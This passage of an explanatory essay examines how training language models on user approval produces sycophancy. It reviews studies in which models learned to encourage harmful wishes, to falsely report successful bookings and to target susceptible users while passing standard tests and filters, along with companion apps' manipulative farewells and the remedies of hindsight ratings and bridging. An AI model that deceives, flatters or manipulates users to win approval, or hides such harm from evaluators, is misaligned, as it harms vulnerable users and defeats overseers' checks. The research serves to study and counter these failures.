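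A rater could favour agreement for two reasons. The agreeing answer may seem kinder or save the user's face, which can sway even a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is accurate. If the second reason is common, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it. It is worth testing because thumbs-up clicks and hearts come from the person who asked the question.

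What a reward model learns depends on how strongly raters prefer agreement in each comparison, as well as how often they prefer it. Suppose agreeing answers win 55 per cent of the time in nine kinds of comparison out of ten, but only 5 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. On the log-odds scale that Bradley–Terry uses, the first nine contribute +0.2 each and the tenth contributes −2.9, so the average is slightly negative and the learned reward favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average, taken over the answers the starting model tends to write, determines whether agreement or correction has the higher mean reward, provided the formula describes the raters' choices exactly. If it describes them only roughly, the average has to be far enough from zero to outweigh the formula's error. Raters who reliably punish blatant errors can therefore offset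 a good deal of mild favouritism towards agreement.

To see how often real reward models are biased, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma's team's test set. Each question came with pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. This happened slightly more often with the challenge than with the suggestion.

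They then checked whether the bias predicted behaviour. Keeping the highest-scoring of a growing number of drafts made the model more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, but more truthful on the rest, which were the majority. However, the answers were written for the experiment, and the questions had known answers, which should make correction easier to reward than it is in personal advice. Commercial developers' reward models may also behave differently from public ones.

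Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the 55 per cent example, this penalty equals the 0.2 gap, and subtracting it returns the policy to an even split. The model would still agree with the mistaken belief half the time, because the method doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier shown that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy when choosing among drafts. But the penalty requires a detector that recognises when an answer endorses the user's view, including by selective emphasis, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn the kinds of endorsement it misses.

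### From flattery to manipulation

The covariance formula applies to any feature that earns approval, not just agreement. That includes a false report of success or encouragement to do something dangerous. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The training method used single conversations marked good or bad, which is the form that clicks take. The researchers repeated the training over several rounds, collecting new ratings each time.

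They built four settings with about 128,000 different openings between them:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
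| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant short-term experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had shown almost none of it outside some of the risky-advice conversations. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

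In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy-style conversations, where many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style runs with a mixed population. A short description at the start of each conversation described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Only the first group rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes. Even when that group made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sound advice. The effect persisted when the descriptions differed in other ways, so it didn't depend on labelling people gullible.

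The policy assigns probabilities separately for each prompt, so encouragement can correlate positively with reward for some users and negatively for others. If anything in the prompt distinguishes the two groups, training can increase harmful encouragement for the first while reducing it for the second, and total approval is highest when it does both. A large majority of sensible raters doesn't protect the minority who reward harmful encouragement, because the majority's ratings shape how the model treats people like themselves.

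Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is poor evidence of intent. But a developer who checks the reasoning for problems could find a reassuring explanation.

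The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic. An experiment of this design cannot show how many real people would give such ratings. It tests the narrower claim that a model will learn through training to single out those people if they exist. Meta's experiment with heart reactions from real users produced nothing like encouragement to take drugs, but averages over a million prompts and some reading of samples would be a weak test for behaviour confined to one user in fifty.

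Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, since a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, such as arguing persuasively for a false answer. An assistant that remembers past conversations can exploit a user more easily because it has detailed information about the person rating its answer.

### Why filters and average scores miss the harm

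Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user ratings while avoiding the damage. They first mixed standard safety data into every round of training, but harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total.

In the second, they had another model, GPT-4o mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was always best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter missed this subtler discouragement, which still earned a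 thumbs-up. In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter caught most of the overt harm, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that passed.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on Sharma's sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as before training, and models trained with 2 per cent exploitable users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not eliminate the behaviour in therapy-style conversations. This is worse than no effect, because it would make a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful.

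If a model encourages harm in nine out of ten conversations with the susceptible 2 per cent of users and never with anyone else, its overall rate is 1.8 per cent. A test whose prompts contain no sign of susceptibility would record zero. Finding the problem requires conversations like those in training, broken down by type of user, and normally only the developer has them. Even with these conversations, GPT-4o mini reliably identified the overt harm but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and risky-advice settings.

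### How sycophantic advice affects users and their ratings

Simulated users can't show whether real people reward sycophancy when it harms them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studies this in advice about personal conflicts. It first measures how often assistants side with the user, then how that affects people.

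Researchers tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the replies that took an explicit position. The typical model took a position in only about a fifth of its replies, so its endorsements made up a much smaller share of all its replies. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 per cent more. It is unclear whether that is a relative increase, which would put the models at about 58 per cent, or a gap in percentage points, which would put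 them at 87 per cent.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States followed. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. The community had decided against the poster in all four disputes. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of approving replies compared with disapproving ones.

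| | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Live conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the approving source more. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving one. Telling people that a human had written the reply raised their opinion of it but didn't change its influence on their judgement. The influence was greater among people who thought the adviser was objective, and many described approving chatbots as "fair" or "honest".

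The lower two rows of the table matter most for reward signals. A quality rating given straight after a conversation is close to what a thumbs-up records, and the intention to come back is an early indicator of a return visit. Both were higher for the reply that left people less willing to make amends. A developer who optimised for either would therefore expect it to rise with sycophancy, and checking one against the other wouldn't reveal the problem.

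The live experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because no independent judge had established who was in the wrong. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the reverse, whatever the user described. Some participants had presumably behaved well and were right to give a lower rating to a chatbot that condemned them. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, at least if one accepts the forum's verdicts, and there too people gave higher ratings to the reply that misjudged them.

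None of the experiments included a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral answers as approval. The results therefore can't separate the effect of approval from that of criticism. They also cover only what people said they intended to do after a single session. People might have rated the advice differently a month later, when they knew whether the friendship had survived. Hindsight ratings are based on this idea.

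### The effect of emotional context

An assistant often has information about its user's mood, from earlier messages or a stored memory, and this changes how readily it criticises them. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same Reddit posts twice, first asking for an opinion of the narrator's conduct as if the narrator were somebody else, then sending the post as the user's own message. One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it, and pushed for a conviction that led to an 18-year sentence. When asked about the narrator, a model called this highly unethical. When the post was sent as the user's own, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been better. When it also had a note that the user had been feeling sad lately, it told the juror that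 some satisfaction at the outcome was understandable.

Across 200 posts about personal conflicts, when models had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, they withheld that judgement from the user between 28 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4 per cent for Llama and none for Claude. Adding information about the user's mood widened the gap for most models, by 17 to 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects, often leading models to avoid a verdict rather than say the user was right.

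Part of the basic gap may have an innocent cause. The first form of the prompt asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post, so a model might leave out a verdict because nobody had requested one. That can't explain the further change when only the mood differed. Li and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim and others in which expressions of sadness made models less accurate on factual questions and more likely to accept a user's false beliefs, especially if the models had been trained to be warm. These results come from finished models, so they don't establish that approval ratings caused the behaviour. But sadness and loneliness are plausible real-life counterparts of the descriptions that Williams's model learned to exploit. If lonely people rate comfort more highly than others do, training on their ratings would reward an assistant for treating them differently.

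### When warmth and agreement are right

Some of that different treatment is surely desirable. A person in distress may need comfort before criticism, and a user who is right should be told so. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit discussions of ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation deliberately and described it as a support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy may be a mistake. The same discussions also include complaints of dependence, and of a chatbot that fed a user's health anxiety by supplying illness statistics on request. Users' reports that affirmation helps them should be taken seriously, but they are also approval ratings and have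 the same weaknesses.

The dispute is partly about what an assistant is for. Meng (2026) raised questions about the *Science* paper's methods and interpretation in a letter to the journal, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Cheng's team conceded in their published response that no single human baseline is ideal, since people use one assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. Their baseline was the judgements of strangers with no stake in the conflict, which suits someone who wants an outside opinion. A close friend might be more lenient or franker.

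Researchers separate sycophancy from kindness and honest agreement in several ways. For factual questions, Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief. The usual test compares the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer after the user has stated the wrong view, so that the model's ignorance isn't counted as flattery. Personal advice has no agreed correct answer to check against, so one of Cheng's experiments with imagined disputes kept the verdict the same and varied the tone between warm and neutral. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making the assistant colder would therefore not have helped these participants, and a warm assistant could have told them they were wrong with the same benefit.

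Li and colleagues compare each model's answers with its own opinion of the same conduct. This avoids a weakness of human baselines, where a model can appear to flatter a poster because its moral judgement differs from Reddit's. The weakness seriously affects the 51 per cent figure, because Reddit had judged against the poster in every case, so any disagreement with the forum counted as siding with the user. But a model that sincerely approved of bad conduct would score as perfectly honest on Li's measure.

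The choice of measure matters once a developer uses it as a penalty in training. Li and colleagues label the position an answer takes and ignore its politeness and empathy, so a penalty on their measure would still allow an assistant to console someone while telling her she owes her sister an apology. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy more broadly as excessive protection of the user's self-image, and counts emotional validation and indirect language among the signs of it when models use them more than people do. This test detects soft evasions that labelling only the verdict would miss, but an assistant trained to reduce its score could become less comforting as well as more honest.

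## Measuring what raters value

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to confront her sister about an unpaid loan, and it encourages her to do so. She keeps chatting for another ten minutes, which is a behavioural signal, and presses thumbs-up, which records her immediate opinion. A month later the sisters are no longer speaking, and she thinks the advice was poor. Developers mostly train on the first two signals because the third arrives late, if at all. Her later judgement draws on information that the earlier signals lack, though it may still be wrong, since the quarrel might have happened anyway.

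### Inferring values from behaviour

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a bowl of crisps to show how behaviour can mislead us about what people want. A party guest eats nearly all the crisps, and a considerate host refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. Even a host who wants only to please can make matters worse, so the mistake doesn't require commercial greed.

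Their model gives the user of a feed two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post or video and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self reaches for the next item with probability p, even once the reflective self has had enough. They call p the content's "moreishness". The averages for a visit are

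session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers those she consumes because she can't stop. She stays away if the net benefit would be negative. In the table, v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and only the moreishness varies.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
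| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | none, because she quits | 0 |

If a platform raised p step by step, her visits would get longer and longer, and then she would abruptly leave. The longest visits leave her with no benefit, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever only moreishness varies. But better content lengthens visits too. With p at zero and q at about 0.93, she also consumes 14 items, but her net benefit is 7 instead of 1. A developer can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone. When moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge, so a developer can't treat all engagement as a bad sign.

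The model assumes that the user correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. Someone with less foresight could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones and gives the pleasure of the crisps no weight of its own. This is an ethical choice that behavioural data cannot settle. Typing a question is more deliberate than scrolling, so p is probably lower for an assistant than for a feed.

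### Value, bias and noise

Asking people directly avoids some of this difficulty, but their answers contain errors of their own. A simple model of a rating is

rating = value + bias + noise

Value is whatever the developer wants to measure. Bias is the error that raters share on average, and noise is the error that varies from one rater to the next and averages to zero. If n people rate an answer independently and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in their average rating has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The expected squared error of the average is therefore bias² + σ²/n, so adding raters reduces the error from noise but not the error from bias.

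Suppose a candid answer deserves 5.0 on a seven-point scale and a flattering one deserves 4.8. Suppose also that flattery adds half a point to people's ratings, about what Cheng's team found for approving replies in live conversations, and that ratings have a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5. With 25 ratings of each answer, the flattering one has the higher average about three times in four. With 400, it does so more than 99 times in 100, so the extra ratings make the developer more confident of the wrong ranking.

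When raters compare two answers, a bias affects the result only if it favours one answer over the other. A generous rater who adds a point to everything does no harm, because the extra points cancel. Opposite biases can also cancel between raters, as when half of them like long answers and the other half dislike them. A shared bias towards one kind of answer does not cancel. To reduce it, a developer has to change the conditions under which people judge, or measure the bias on a smaller set of trusted judgements and correct for it.

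### Twitter's ranking and companions' farewells

Research on Twitter makes it possible to compare what people do with what they say. In Twitter's own experiments, people stayed on the site longer when tweets were ranked by predicted engagement than when the latest tweets came first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 users what they thought of the tweets each method showed them. For each person, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked several questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

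Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked the political ones less, by 0.18. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Readers felt more of every emotion measured, including happiness and anger. The researchers had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring people back.

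The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person, by choosing the ten that each user had said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same, so stated preferences were slanted too. The pool gave users little choice, since it was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Participants also answered straight after reading each tweet, so the study compares behaviour with immediate opinion, not with what they would have endorsed on reflection.

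Companion apps are a closer comparison to AI assistants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye, using GPT-4o to play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies to a farewell used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

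To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint of something still to tell | 3.60 | 98 |
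| "Grabbing" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Participants then rated how they had felt when they received the reply, so that the researchers could test which feelings explained the extra use. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). Anger explained the additional messages and words under all five manipulative replies, but not the additional time, probably because angry people sent a quick retort and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra use. These explanations are less secure than the effects in the table, because the experiment randomised the replies but not the feelings. But a second experiment with 1,160 people supports the result on enjoyment. The hint raised curiosity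 by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was the same with or without it.

In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they were leaving, and over 40 per cent of users were just being polite. A reward for further messages would count all of these conversations as successes.

Complaints would reveal only part of the problem. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. The arm-grabbing reply raised the average from 46 to 74 out of 100, but the average for the hint, which had held people longest, was 43. The same participants still rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Whether a survey reveals the problem therefore depends on the question. The PARETO study, which belongs with the rules for balancing approval between groups,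 compares approval questions directly.

### Asking later

The most direct remedy is to ask users later whether the advice helped. A developer picks a sample of conversations and waits as long as the subject requires before asking each user (a day for a recipe, perhaps a year for a change of job). The developer then trains a reward model to predict the delayed answers from the original conversations, and can use its predictions to train the assistant without waiting each time.

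The delay slows development, and the developer has to keep a link between the survey and a possibly sensitive conversation. Low response rates are a worse problem, because people who reply may differ from those who don't. If an assistant helped 80 per cent of users, but the rest are twice as likely to answer the survey, only about 67 per cent of the replies will be favourable, however many surveys the developer sends.

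Outcomes also depend on luck. An assistant that advises against a reckless investment looks foolish if the investment doubles. Luck averages out over many cases, but the error from users not knowing how the alternative would have gone does not. A user who confronts her sister knows how that went, but not what a friendly phone call would have achieved. If an assistant persuades a user that she was in the right, she may still think so a year later and report that the advice was excellent.

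Return visits are a delayed signal that is easier to collect. In Kleinberg's model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return is better evidence of value than a long session. Agarwal and others, cited by Milli and colleagues, use the timing of returns to infer whether recommendations serve people's considered preferences. That inference is weaker for an assistant whose heaviest users may be lonely or unwell.

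### Simulating the consequences

A developer can have a model invent a plausible consequence and show it to the evaluator, instead of waiting for a real one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main test is set in an online shop, and the procedure has five steps.

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all the product data and the customer can't.
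2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A second language model, called the world model, generates the consequence, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K.
4. An evaluator compares two such episodes, including their consequences, and chooses the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, either through a reward model or directly.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on choices that the evaluator made before learning the consequence. Llama 3.1 70B served as both the evaluator and the world model, and the chatbots were smaller Llama models. Each setting had 10,000 training comparisons. The researchers gave a score of −1 if the customer bought a product that failed their requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid,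 so the best possible score was 1.

Satisfaction rose during training with immediate judgements, while this true utility fell below zero. In one example, none of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with immediate judgements claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

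| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The chatbots differ greatly in the other rows, although the study used only ten shopping scenarios and replies generated in advance. It tested the chatbots on people, but the training preferences came from a language model, so the results do not show how people would judge simulated outcomes.

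The shop is an easy case for hindsight because the "consequence" was already in the product data. A rater with the data sheet could have caught the false 8K claim immediately, so the experiment supports giving raters the relevant facts at least as strongly as it supports simulating the future. Raters have no data sheet for checking advice about a sister or a career, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulation.

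Simulated consequences may also be false, but Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems. Without hindsight, the evaluator has to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its score by making that guess more optimistic. If the world model isn't given the conversation, the chatbot's wording can't influence the simulated outcome, so the chatbot can't raise its score by misleading the evaluator.

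The argument holds for how an assistant words its advice, but not for which advice it gives. Suppose the world model simulates success in 70 per cent of career changes when the true figure is 40. An assistant can then raise its score by recommending career changes, without misleading anyone about the odds. The shared error is now in the simulator rather than in the evaluator's expectations, and training can still exploit it. The evaluator also still reads the conversation and may reward charm for its own sake. A developer could limit the effect of the simulator's errors by comparing simulated outcomes with real ones from delayed surveys, topic by topic, and leaving out the topics where they differ. An advantage of simulation over real hindsight is that the evaluator can compare what follows from two different answers.

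### Inferring value from a rare, trusted signal

Products also collect a few signals that are hard to misread. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one from Twitter, a click on "See less often", to work out what the ambiguous signals mean. They treated the value of a notification as a hidden yes-or-no quantity and assumed that nobody makes this click, which they call the anchor, on a notification they value.

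In an invented example, people click "See less often" on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they click it on 0.2 per cent of the notifications they reply to, about a tenth of those were unwanted, so a reply indicates value nine times in ten. If they click it on 0.6 per cent of the notifications they open, opening one indicates value only seven times in ten. The developer can therefore use the rare clicks to weight replies and opens, rather than guess how many opens are worth one reply.

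The calculation fails if a behaviour changes the chance of a complaint for reasons other than the notification's value. People often have to open a notification to find out that they dislike it, so opened notifications attract more complaints even when they are no worse than unopened ones. Milli and colleagues ignored this link in the first realistic version of their model. That version started with a 50 per cent chance that a notification was valuable, then lowered the estimate to 44 per cent if the user opened it and 25 per cent if they watched its video. When they added the link, the estimates rose to 69 and 77 per cent.

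The method is easy to run because it uses existing logs, three days' worth in this case. Its drawback is that it relies on the researchers' assumptions. For example, they assumed that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm did. They also added the missing link because the earlier results looked wrong, so they ultimately judged the results by their own expectations. They recommend checking the estimates against surveys, which they hadn't yet done.

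An AI developer would need an equally trustworthy anchor, perhaps a user's report of a specific factual error. Heart reactions would be unsuitable because people also give them when saying goodbye. Even a good anchor covers only the faults that users notice. Users who are happily deceived don't complain, and the model would count their silence as evidence of value.

### Time, information and discussion

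A developer can also improve raters' judgements. A rater might first choose between two answers on their own, then check the answers' claims against sources and choose again, then read other raters' reasons and make a final choice. Recording all three choices shows how much each stage changes people's minds. If first impressions favour flattering answers by half a point and final judgements favour them by a tenth of a point, the developer can estimate the difference on a small set of answers and subtract it from the quick ratings of the rest.

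Giving raters background information and time to reflect is expensive. At $50 an hour, roughly what one of OpenAI's reviewers reported earning, 100,000 comparisons cost about $83,000 if each takes a minute and $2.5 million if each takes half an hour. Whoever selects the background information can also introduce a slant, and long reflection gives raters time to build a case for their first impression.

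Discussion also makes averaging less effective, because averaging relies on raters' errors being independent, and people who have talked to one another tend to make the same mistakes. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation c, the average error of n raters has variance σ²(c + (1 − c)/n), which never falls below cσ². At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand raters are no better than five independent ones. Collecting private judgements first and holding discussions in separate small groups preserves some independence.

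Even a well-informed judgement made after long thought may be the wrong one to train on. People asked to reflect may describe the preferences they would like to have, such as wanting to read only serious journalism and hear every criticism. They could find an assistant trained on those preferences tiresome to use.

### What a rating is for

The measurement model still needs a definition of "value", and Coyne's three roles for raters each give a different one. Value could be what the designers would have said, the truth or the community's actual opinion, or whatever the raters decide. A preference for gentle wording could therefore be a bias if raters are extending the designers' judgement, but a legitimate vote if they have the authority to decide.

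Projects have differed in whose values they measure. Coyne cites OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences" and favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic's early work let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to gather a range of independent views. Gordon and others' "jury learning" has the developer decide which groups of people determine a result, and in what proportions.

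Each role calls for a different question. Raters extend the designers' judgement when they answer "Which answer best fits company policy?", provide evidence when they answer "Would most people find this offensive?", and make a decision when they answer "Should the system be able to produce this?" Many instructions only ask which answer is more helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne argues that raters then have to guess their role, and that this may explain part of their frequent disagreement. The roles also conflict. A company that wants to learn what the public thinks defeats its purpose if it dismisses raters who disagree with its staff.

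The main dispute is over who should decide questions that no fact settles. A company has a reputation to protect and some right to choose how its product talks, and it is clearly responsible for any decisions it makes. But a small group of designers would then be setting the terms on which millions of people discuss politics. Coyne proposes that designers use their own judgement on tone, rely on evidence for medical doses and community standards of offence, and leave political controversies to a representative public body. He leaves open how to weigh the results against each other.

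The authority role is also hard to fill. Coyne argues that a single annotator has no authority, and that a group gains it only if it is representative and the company has agreed to be bound by its decisions. Paid raters whom a company recruits and can overrule meet neither condition. If the company still says that "the public" chose its assistant's behaviour, it shifts the blame for any harm while keeping control.

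Users rating their own conversations are a special case. The woman with the difficult sister has a strong claim to decide what she wants from the relationship, but no special claim to know whether the assistant described the law on unpaid loans correctly. A single thumbs-up combines both judgments, so a developer who wants to defer to her on the relationship but not on the law has to ask about each separately.

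### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more radically that preferences are the wrong thing to measure, so better measurement won't help. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by values such as honesty or kindness, and that some values can't be placed on a common scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

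Reward models also put answers on a common scale. Suppose a bereaved man receives a frank answer and a consoling one, and raters split evenly between them. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the two answers equal scores. If they were equal, a slight improvement to the frank answer, such as fixing a clumsy sentence, should tip the choice in its favour. Many people would remain just as torn, because they had judged the answers different in ways they couldn't trade off, rather than equal in value. A single score can't represent that difference.

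One reply is that somebody still has to judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being honest or suitably kind, and that judgement will also contain bias and noise. Ratings can serve as evidence for it. On this view, the objection applies more to asking raters "Which do you prefer?" than to using raters at all. Preferences also reveal faults that nobody thought to write into a standard, such as when an assistant's answers are correct and polite but exhausting to read.

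Another reply is that professional standards can be paternalistic, and that negotiation between groups with unequal influence may produce standards that suit the stronger ones. Zhi-Xuan's team could answer that preference-based training has the same problem less visibly, since somebody already chooses the raters and the questions. That seems right, but both approaches still need a fair way to combine the views of people who disagree.

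The objection is strongest where a role has established duties. A doctor who tells patients what they want to hear has failed at the job, even if the patients give high ratings, and an assistant that answers medical questions could reasonably be held to the same standard. The objection is weaker for a joke or a birthday poem, where pleasing the person is most of the task.

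## Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

An average rating mostly reflects whichever group supplies most of the raters. If 70 per cent of them share a political outlook, an answer can score well by pleasing that group, even if it annoys everyone else. Bridging is a scoring method that favours items rated highly by people who usually disagree. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and governance, proposed it in 2022 as an alternative to ranking social media by engagement. He and Luke Thorburn later extended the idea to other recommendation systems and to collective decisions.

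The best-known working example is Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. YouTube and TikTok have started similar programmes. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes one for Facebook, Instagram and Threads that relies on users instead of outside fact-checking organisations.

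### Separating quality from viewpoint

X's Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. The notes with the most helpful ratings appeared on the site, whoever gave them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies which found that contributors favoured notes by their political allies and clustered into opposing camps. A note could therefore appear with helpful ratings from only one camp. A 2022 paper by Wojcik and others describes the bridging algorithm that replaced the original rule.

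Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the algorithm counts these as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- The global intercept μ absorbs the general level of ratings across the whole programme.
- The user intercept i_u absorbs this rater's generosity, since some people mark nearly everything as helpful.
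- The product f_u·f_n absorbs viewpoint. The rater's factor f_u is a position on a scale and the note's factor f_n is its slant on the same scale, so the product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
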